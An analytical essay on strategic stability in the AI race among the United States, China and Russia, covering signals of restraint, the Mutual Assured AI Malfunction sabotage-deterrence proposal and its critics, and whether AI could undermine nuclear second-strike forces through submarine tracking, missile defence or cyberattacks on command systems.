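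Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Kreps, sets out three ways for the leading state to prevent an attack on its AI programme. It can protect its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival. Threats do little against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Protection partly undermines reassurance, because a government that conceals its laboratories worries its rival more.

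### Signals of restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Patell and Guest, is the most detailed attempt to work out how the United States could reassure its rivals. They take four kinds of costly signal from international relations research and add "foreclosure guarantees," which would make certain uses of AI impossible.

| Method | How it works | A concrete measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
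| Tying hands | The US pays later, but only if it breaks its word | A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Voters may not punish a broken promise to a rival |
| Sunk costs | The US pays now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems follow written rules, including respect for other states' sovereignty | An aggressive government would pay too |
| Instalment costs | The US pays over time, whatever it does | Funding that research every year | An aggressive government would pay too |
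| Reducible costs | The US pays now and recovers the cost by keeping its word | Keeping AI chips in a third country that could seize or destroy them | The US might take them back by force, or no longer need them |
| Foreclosure guarantees | The US loses the ability to do the feared thing | Weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Rivals would need to know that no other weapons existed |

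The paper's model formalises the worry that an aggressive government would promise restraint and break its word once it had a decisive lead. The rival must choose whether to fight at once, which would harm both sides, without knowing whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive leader gains V by using its advantage but incurs m, the penalty for breaking its promise, so it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. If V is 1,000 and m is 300, breaking the promise brings a net gain of 700. Sunk and instalment costs don't affect the decision, since the leader bears them whether or not it keeps the promise.

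That leaves penalties larger than the gain and measures that remove the option, both of which are hard to design. AI might make a country so rich that chips held abroad no longer mattered to it. A consultation law could fail to cover the case it was meant for. One earlier bill covered only operations expected to last more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might be over in hours. A weapon that fires only in response to an attack has to detect whether one has happened, and both sides would have reason to fool it. Patell and Guest suggest a simpler version, a missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. But such a missile could not retaliate either, so the United States could accept this only for weapons that its nuclear deterrent does not need.

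The rival does not need to be certain of its safety to hold back, however. In the model, it fights only if the chance of being trampled is greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from being trampled. If war would do it 600 units of harm and being trampled 1,000, that threshold is 60 per cent. A government that put the chance at 70 per cent would hold back if American measures lowered its estimate to 50 per cent. Since a nuclear war might be nearly as bad as being trampled, the real threshold could be higher, and modest measures might be enough.

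### Would Beijing or Moscow believe it?

Washington is least likely to accept the measures that would do most to convince a rival. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now agree to limit its sovereignty by putting chips in escrow or building self-restraining weapons. Promises are easier to obtain. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he called the American companies' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Theorists call this kind of promise cheap talk because a government gives up nothing by making it. Regular meetings still have some value because they give each government fresh evidence of what the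 other intends.

China and Russia also have reason to doubt that an American promise will outlast the president who makes it. Both were parties to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the United States left in 2018 under a new president. Patell and Guest cite the agreement's "snapback" clause, which could automatically restore UN sanctions on Iran, as a precedent for automatic penalties. But the United States faced no such penalty when it left.

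China may be somewhat easier to reassure than Russia, because a government that expects to catch up needs American restraint only until it does. Russia has less prospect of catching up and would need a more lasting commitment, although it depends less on anyone's promises as long as its large nuclear arsenal can survive an attack. Trump's language does not help reassure either country. On 4 December 2026 a state-funded Russian outlet reported that he had called the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world (Life.ru's *Трамп заявил о превосходстве США над Китаем в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026)).

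Chinese responses to the primacy argument mostly deny that the American lead will last. *美财长贝森特：中国AI一旦领先美军费再多也没用* (2026), a commentary on Bessent's September remarks from the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), argued that American technology restrictions only spur Chinese breakthroughs. It said that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform as well as mainstream American ones at a fraction of the cost.

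In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI. The news site Guancha dismissed this as wild talk in its headline (观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026)). It contrasted his remarks with a May statement by the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that the two AI powers should work together on developing and governing the technology. Guancha also reported that the day before Bessent spoke, China had put ten American entities, including two major rare-earth companies, under export controls. After Trump's UN speech, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua presented him as rejecting international regulation while the UN secretary-general and Brazil's president called for it (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). Its report did not mention that China, like the United States, had not joined an appeal by leaders of more than 20 countries for binding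 safety measures (The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026)).

None of these Chinese sources contains a threat to use force to stop an American lead, though public commentary probably would not reveal it if the leadership were considering force. If Chinese leaders really believe they will catch up, they have little reason to start a preventive war, but also little reason to defer to the United States. The danger of such a war would be greater if they lost that confidence and still did not trust American restraint.

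## The view that rivals can deter each other by threatening sabotage

A government that has lost hope of catching up in AI and does not trust its rival's restraint still has an option short of war, which is to sabotage the rival's project or threaten to. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper of March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that such threats could keep the peace, and they named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers.

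### What MAIM threatens

MAIM is meant to deter any country from trying to become the sole owner of superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that such an attempt endangers other countries whether the builder keeps control of its system or loses it. Rival governments therefore have a strong reason to stop the project early, and a government that expects to be stopped should see little point in starting.

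Strategists describe the threat as an escalation ladder, which starts with espionage and rises through covert cyberattacks, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to a wider war. A government that escalates slowly shows how worried it is and leaves its rival time to negotiate.

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want governments to agree on what each rung of the escalation ladder means, so that nobody mistakes minor sabotage for the start of a war. They also want governments to tell one another which projects would provoke them, chiefly an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. They recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and sparing those that only run consumer services. They would have countries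 let others check what their large facilities are doing, and avoid hardening their AI projects too heavily, because the threat of sabotage deters only while sabotage remains possible.

Besides giving advice, the paper claims that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents wrote only that they expected it to become the default regime, which is easier to defend. Washington shows no sign of holding back for fear of sabotage, and the Chinese responses quoted earlier contain no threat of it. A defender of MAIM could answer that no country has yet begun a full recursion, so nothing has triggered the threat. But since nobody has made the threat, a government would be deterred only if it expected sabotage anyway.

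IAPS's Oscar Delaney has tried to estimate how likely the prediction is to come true. He puts the chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at 70 per cent. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. Small changes to the estimates affect the result considerably. Lowering each by ten points gives 15 per cent, and raising each by ten gives 39 per cent.

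### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which both sides had a secure second strike, but the two forms of deterrence differ in ways that affect stability.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker destroys | Cities and the people in them | An AI project |
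| When a government carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack, in retaliation | Before the rival completes its system, to prevent it |
| How visible the trigger is | Satellites and radar detect missile launches within minutes | Research progress is mostly hidden in code and private offices |
| Whether the victim can retaliate | Yes, if enough of its weapons survive | Yes, because sabotage leaves its armed forces intact |

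The last row creates the most trouble for MAIM. Under MAD, the country that carries out the threat has already suffered a nuclear attack and has little left to lose. Under MAIM, that country has to attack first, against a nuclear power whose forces are intact. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the victim could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. They cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that American domination, which may never come, is a smaller risk than a nuclear war that could start within a week of the sabotage.

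Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. They argue that MAIM works by pre-emption, so it needs no secure retaliatory force. The victim also doesn't have to know who attacked it, since a government can fear losing its project without knowing which rival would be responsible. This is a fair answer on attribution but a weaker one on the victim's retaliation, because they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

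They also use the ambiguous American threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks, but as evidence that deterrence can work without precise red lines. No rival has taken down the American power grid, even though nobody knows exactly how the United States would respond. But if that threat protects the grid, it may also protect American data centres, in which case China's threat to sabotage them would not work as a deterrent.

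Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, because it requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Defenders of MAIM have to reply that an attack on a vulnerable AI project would be meant to preserve a balance, whereas an attack on a vulnerable missile would be meant to win a war. The state under attack might not see that difference.

### Seeing what the rival is doing

MAIM requires each government to judge how close another country is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that either Washington or Beijing can do this reliably. He explains that intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably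 less to develop than its leading American counterparts, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. A breakthrough may also come faster than an agency can report it, and America has at least a dozen labs, some with several sites, which makes them hard to monitor. A spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to get there, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft.

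Either a false alarm or a missed advance could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was trying to build superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might fail to notice a new kind of model.

False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that in any year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance. An intelligence agency detects a real bid 80 per cent of the time and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Real alarms then come in 4 per cent of years and false alarms in 9.5 per cent, so about 70 per cent of all alarms are false. If inspections or other verification cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, only about a fifth of alarms would be false. This is why MAIM's proponents care so much about transparency, even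 though they say MAIM can begin without a treaty.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but under MAIM governments are meant to act on it, which makes each error more harmful. Their better answer is the escalation ladder, which lets a government respond to an alarm with more spying or limited interference. A mistake then does much less damage than a missile strike would, and the rival has a chance to explain itself. Arnold, who describes what amounts to Schelling's loop of mutual fear, would presumably reply that a leader who expects a breakthrough within days will skip the lower rungs.

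The argument therefore depends partly on how long a recursion would last. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks it could take days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. MAIM requires a recursion of intermediate length. If progress is very fast, nobody can react, and if it is slow enough, the leader may never gain an advantage that would justify an attack.

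### Whether the threat would stop anyone

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made an early objection to MAIM: a country loses its superintelligence programme whether it gives it up or goes ahead and is sabotaged, so it may as well try. This objection does not depend on visibility. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise starts from the idea that deterrence must penalise the unwanted action, and finds that MAIM in its original form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

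A small model makes the objection more exact. Let G be the value of winning sole control of superintelligence, R the value of holding back, M the value of being left with a sabotaged programme, and s the chance that sabotage succeeds. Racing is worth (1 − s)G + sM, so holding back is better only if

s > (G − R) / (G − M)

If holding back is no better than suffering sabotage, R equals M and the right-hand side is 1. No threat of sabotage can then deter, which is the objection of Rehman and his colleagues in algebraic form. If G is 1,000, R is 100 and M is −100, sabotage must have more than an 82 per cent chance of success to deter. If restraint is worth 300, because the country keeps a thriving AI industry and gives up only the recursion, the threshold falls to 64 per cent. MAIM's focus on one dangerous activity, rather than on AI development as a whole, therefore matters because it gives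 a country something to lose by racing.

A larger prize also raises the required chance of success, which reaches 98 per cent if G rises to 10,000 with R at 100. Some critics treat the prize as unlimited and conclude that MAIM has no equilibrium in which both sides hold back. That follows from their assumptions, but a government that placed an unlimited value on dominance would accept any risk of nuclear war to get it, so MAD would not restrain it either. The contest can still have another kind of equilibrium. In Root's game it is mutual sabotage, which the players carry out, whereas MAIM's proponents hope for a stable threat of sabotage.

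Hendrycks and Khoja think the policy would be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and it would confirm its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. Other governments could then justifiably consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". The steps left at that point are the most violent ones, so this offers little reassurance.

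Rehman and his colleagues also doubted that either country could carry out the full threat. An attacker might have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland, and they thought neither side could do that without nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to block it. Because nobody would know when the decisive moment had come, each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

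Part of this disagreement is about what sabotage has to achieve. Delaying the one project closest to superintelligence would require much less than destroying a national AI industry, which would mean hitting a great many targets. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that large AI facilities are hard to hide or bury and that security at most labs is lax. A short delay might be enough if the attacker is close behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so an attack that delayed the Americans by six months would have erased their lead. But the attacker would have to repeat the attack, each time against a better prepared and angrier victim.

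Leaders' willingness to order sabotage may depend on what they think AI can do. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six exercises in which participants discussed how the president should respond to an AI crisis presented through intelligence reports. Those who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first favoured a more aggressive response. Exercises are weak evidence about real decisions because no country is at risk, but this result fits the expectation that MAIM becomes more likely as more officials come to believe AI could give a decisive advantage.

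### What sabotage did to nuclear programmes

Governments have a long record of attacking one another's nuclear programmes. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in the Syrian desert in 2007. Syria never rebuilt its reactor and did not retaliate. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found that the Osirak bombing led Saddam Hussein to commit to a secret weapons programme, which continued until the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed.

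Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of cyber sabotage. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Some American officials said it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, while outside experts suspected that the delay was much shorter. Iran replaced the machines, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000. It made a larger cut under the 2015 nuclear agreement, reducing that number to about 6,000 and giving up nearly all its enriched uranium. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran gradually resumed work beyond the agreement's limits.

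In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several leading nuclear scientists, and the United States then struck three of the most important facilities. Donald Trump declared them obliterated. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed by a few months, but the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. International inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The attacks therefore set back Iran's ability to produce more material but made it harder to know what Iran still had.

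The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, less than a year after the strikes of 2025. The new war had wider aims than the nuclear programme, but the attackers evidently did not think the earlier strikes had resolved the nuclear problem. It is hard to judge from outside how much further the new attacks delayed a bomb, because inspectors had already lost sight of much of the programme. Neither round of attacks could remove what Iranian engineers knew. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Wildeford and Delaney had written that governments regarded missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, and that norm now looks weaker. But Iran struck commercial facilities in the Gulf during a war already under way, which is very different from striking an AI project inside the United States or China.

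These cases support the claim that sabotage can delay a programme, often by months and sometimes by years. They give less support to the claim that threatening sabotage prevents one. Iran kept enriching uranium through two decades of sabotage, assassinations and open threats. It may have stopped short of building a bomb partly because it feared an attack. Other countries may never have started a programme for the same reason, though successful deterrence would leave little evidence. But none of the countries that Israel and the United States bombed had nuclear weapons, and in 1964, when China was about to get them, the United States decided against a strike. MAIM would require attacks on states that have had nuclear weapons for decades.

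### Making an attack pointless

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a rival strategy that would protect AI projects from sabotage. They argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would do little to set it back, and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whichever country leads, rather than to win the race or slow it. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

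Mueller had described the defensive part in his 2025 chapter for Kreps and colleagues. A country can intercept attacks, hide or strengthen its facilities, or keep spare capacity at home and in allied countries so that no single loss stops the work. Most of these measures cost money or slow research, and the country has to take them before it knows whether anyone will attack. Companies own most of the American facilities, so somebody would have to pay or compel them to add protection. Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed.

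In the first-strike formula, V* is how much a rival must value stopping the project before an attack becomes worthwhile. Suppose the rival loses 10 by attacking and another 100 to retaliation if the attack fails. If the attack has an 80 per cent chance of success, V* is about 38. If resilience cuts that chance to 20 per cent, V* rises to 450. But for covert sabotage, where the rival loses only 1 and faces no retaliation, the same improvement raises V* only from 1.25 to 5. Mueller likewise argues that a low chance of success does little to discourage an attacker who loses little by trying. Resilience is therefore better at deterring missile strikes than deniable sabotage, though it also limits the damage that sabotage does.

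The two strategies conflict over how vulnerable AI projects should be. MAIM needs them to remain vulnerable, since the threat of sabotage is otherwise empty, and Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might even oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. Frelinger and Mueller want an attack to achieve so little that no one attempts it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a heavily hardened and secretive project looks like preparation for a bid for dominance. They warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

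That warning shows that resilience alone leaves a gap. Resilience calms a government that fears an attack on its AI industry, but it may frighten one that fears domination, because it removes the rival's option of limited sabotage and leaves only larger attacks. The other half of Rideout, the defences against AI-enabled weapons, is meant to reduce that fear. If China and Russia could also withstand whatever an American superintelligence helped to invent, they could safely lose the race and would have no need to stop it. Mazarr proposes adding formal promises not to attack one another's AI projects, but these would have the same credibility problems as all such promises.

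Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, which would give each country time to build defences against the other's advances. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about a jump that would leave no time for this. If one country made such a jump, resilient data centres would mainly protect that country, and its rivals would have to rely on their existing nuclear forces.

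## The view that nuclear deterrence will hold

Existing nuclear forces may be enough to protect a country that falls behind in AI. James Fearon, whose 1995 paper described the commitment problem, argues in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" that AI is unlikely to let any country escape nuclear retaliation, however far ahead it gets. The essay appears in the RAND and Perry World House volume by Kreps and colleagues. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, reached much the same conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, and discussed the technical details in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If they are right, a country that loses the AI race keeps its most important protection and has much less reason to start a preventive war or sabotage a rival's data centres.

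### Why a few warheads are enough

Before 1945 a state usually had to defeat an army before it could destroy the cities behind it. Fearon, following Schelling, thinks nuclear weapons changed politics mainly by removing that step. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States, and Winter-Levy says the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic output. Yet the United States can neither invade North Korea safely nor make it give up its weapons. An AI boom that made the United States several times richer would therefore not, by itself, give it much more power over a nuclear-armed rival.

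Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake. Deterrence, in Fearon's sense, can hold even while two governments accept a rising risk of nuclear war over Taiwan.

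A country could escape retaliation by destroying its rival's weapons, cutting the links that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever the rival launched. Strategists disagree about how completely it would have to succeed. Most academic theorists hold that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the damage would make any victory meaningless. But the American government has long pursued damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy points out that no technology can settle what counts as unacceptable damage. That threshold matters because AI could plausibly make it easier to destroy 90 per cent of an arsenal long before it made a perfect strike possible.

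### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 missile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently. On average five survive, and the chance that none do is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. If there is also a separate, independent 5 per cent chance that a single failure, such as a flaw in the communications network, disables the whole force at once, the chance of losing every launcher rises to about 5.6 per cent.

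| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 100 | With a 5% chance of a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 5% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 40% |

Shared failures matter more than better tracking until tracking is nearly perfect. An attacker who raises the chance of tracking each launcher from 90 to 95 per cent still almost certainly fails. But even at 95 per cent, one hidden flaw in the defender's network raises the chance of complete success about ninefold, from 0.6 to 5.6 per cent. In the first-strike formula, with a loss of 10 from the attack and 1,000 from retaliation, that increase lowers the prize that would justify an attack from about 170,000 to 17,000. At a 37 per cent chance of success, the prize falls to about 1,800.

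The attacker can suffer shared failures too. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the defender has found a decoy the tracking software cannot recognise, many launchers may survive together, and improving the software's ordinary accuracy does not remove that risk. Fearon notes that the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together in the real world, so he doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate its chances of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report that it had located every Chinese weapon, and then risk the country on it.

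### Tracking submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of most arsenals to find. Radar is nearly useless underwater because seawater absorbs radio waves, so navies listen for submarines instead, and modern submarines are quieter than much of the ocean around them. In 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic, apparently without having detected each other.

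AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately. Winter-Levy describes a system that would merge sonar recordings with satellite radar images of wakes and readings from magnetic sensors, which detect the small disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. Underwater drones could patrol between fixed sensors. Pruet and colleagues add that AI is starting to help researchers search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, and that these materials could make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. Nobody had confirmed a breakthrough when they wrote in February 2026.

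A submarine's magnetic disturbance fades with roughly the cube of distance, so a magnetic detector a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. If today's detectors can find a submarine within half a kilometre, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 13 million of them. Extending the range to five kilometres would cut the number to about 130,000. These figures are illustrative and ignore background noise, but they suggest why both sides of the debate over whether submarines will stay hidden can sound reasonable. A network of 130,000 sensors would be an enormous project that rivals could see and sabotage, but a rich country could build one if AI had made its factories far more productive.

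The hunted side can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can keep their submarines near home, where their own sensors and ships protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion from his colleague Andrew Lim that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai if the oceans became transparent.

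Winter-Levy cites a recent paper in which Tom Stefanick examines many of these moves and countermoves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. However, according to research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines unusually well between the 1960s and the 1980s, because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but the case shows that a great power's second-strike force can have a weakness for years.

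The danger also varies by country. Britain relies entirely on submarines and normally has one on patrol, so an attacker would have to find only one vessel. Russia would still have hundreds of missiles on land if it lost its submarines.

### Tracking mobile missiles

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. Finding them is a more familiar use of AI. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. It also has plenty of pictures of the launchers, since China drives them through Beijing in parades, and software trained on those pictures could search the satellite images for launchers.

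In most public models of an attack on truck-mounted missile launchers, the attacker destroys the whole area a launcher might have reached. Suppose a launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. Thirty minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area that takes at least 100 warheads to cover. After five minutes, the area takes at least three. Faster tracking therefore greatly reduces the number of warheads needed, because the area grows with the square of the time. But a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, during which the launcher keeps moving. Even with perfect satellite tracking, the attacker would need to fire from much closer or redirect its warheads in flight.

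Doubling a launcher's speed also quadruples the area it could be in, which is why Winter-Levy mentions driving faster as a countermeasure. Roads and terrain reduce these areas because a heavy truck cannot go everywhere, but it can hide in tunnels and under bridges. Lalwani, drawing on a paper by the physicist Thomas MacDonald, lists other cheap measures, including putting netting over roads, moving at night or under cloud, and using dummy launchers. In a war, the defender could also shoot at the satellites.

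Wars against countries without nuclear weapons give some evidence of how well an attacker can find and destroy missile launchers. In 1991 American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but the US Air Force's survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed any, partly because decoys and ordinary trucks looked so similar. In June 2025, while its aircraft flew almost freely over Iran, Israel said it had put roughly half of Iran's launchers out of action. If that figure is right, it is a large improvement, but it is still far below 95 per cent, and Iran kept firing until the ceasefire.

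Edward Geist of RAND makes the stronger claim that combining all the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable for any machine. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far, and his caution seems right, because a problem that is intractable to solve exactly can still have good approximate solutions. Geist's point about missing information is harder to dispute, because no algorithm can recover the position of a truck that no sensor recorded. AI can also help the defender produce false evidence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes Geist's phrase for this, a "fog of war machine".

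### Missile defence and Golden Dome

A country that cannot find every missile might try to shoot down the ones it missed. It would have less than 30 minutes to detect the launches, identify the warheads and hit them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could predict the warheads' paths faster and better distinguish them from decoys, and it might help engineers design lighter interceptors. But software learns to recognise decoys from examples, and rivals have good reason to hide their decoys or stage misleading tests. Decoys also usually cost less than interceptors.

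The United States is nonetheless trying to build a missile shield. Donald Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for one that would defend against every kind of adversary, including Russia and China. The programme, Golden Dome, now has a narrower first aim. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to defending against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, connects existing sensors and weapons. The second, due in 2035, relies on technologies still in development, such as lasers.

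So far the Golden Dome programme has mostly tested software. The first large-scale trials checked the command system and the links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). In November the deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the command system had "passed with flying colors", though the Pentagon has released few details (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

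Golden Dome's most ambitious component is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines were still burning (Foreign Policy Research Institute, *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, 2026). Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests begin in 2027. The fleet does not yet exist (Scoles, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, 2026), and Guetlein has acknowledged that it may never be affordable (Defense One, *Space-based missile defense may cost too much for Golden Dome*, 2026).

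The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives the best public estimate of what a full system could do. It puts the cost at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, whereas Guetlein's figure for the Pentagon's own design is $185 billion over ten. The office assumed 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once (The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*). So many are needed because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and nearly all of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile rises. At the same ratio, stopping 100 missiles launched together would take 78,000 interceptors. The whole system, including its ground-based layers, could deal with a small Russian or Chinese attack, but a full-scale one would overwhelm it (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost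 $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*).

Moscow and Beijing also have to consider how the shield would perform after an American first strike. In the earlier example, 100 launchers each carry one warhead and have a 5 per cent chance of surviving. If a defence stops 80 per cent of the warheads that the survivors fire, each of the 100 launchers has only a 1 per cent chance of landing a warhead, and the chance that none gets through is about 37 per cent. A mediocre shield therefore helps the attacker as much as raising its tracking from 95 to 99 per cent. Planners can reasonably worry about such a defence even if it would fail against a full attack, although decoys and missiles with several warheads weaken the effect considerably.

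Rivals can also get around a shield by using manoeuvring hypersonic missiles or by putting warheads briefly into orbit so that they arrive from an unexpected direction. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. Fearon thinks a country facing a perfect shield could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities or hide them near the rival's ports, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in 2025 to attack its bombers. This would preserve deterrence, but it would be dangerous because someone else might get hold of a hidden bomb, and a country that discovered one would have good reason to think an attack had begun.

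### Cyberattack on command systems

The shared failure in the launcher example would most plausibly come through nuclear command and control. The American network has more than 150 separate systems, including early-warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. An attacker who disabled enough of them might keep an order to retaliate from getting through, without finding a single submarine. AI can help an attacker search for software flaws and plan an intrusion. Winter-Levy calls cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to undermine a second strike, and the hardest for outsiders to assess.

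Several defences do not require AI as good as the adversary's. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Governments can disconnect important equipment from outside networks, keep old analogue systems and run backups on different software. Fearon suggests pairing encryption with printed tables of random codes. If operators use each code only once, no advance in codebreaking helps an attacker work out the code, including any behind the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the US government in 2026. An attacker could still jam the message or have a spy copy the table.

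Cutting off headquarters' communications may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership appeared to be dead. An attacker would have to defeat these arrangements too. Fearon notes that most cyber damage is temporary, so the attacker would need to destroy the weapons before the victim restored its communications.

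To be ready, the attacker must also keep hidden access to the rival's network, perhaps for years, and a rival that discovered it could take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker can rehearse only on a model of the network, which is only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence. Fearon thinks mutual penetration might even discourage war slightly, since neither side could be sure that its own systems would work.

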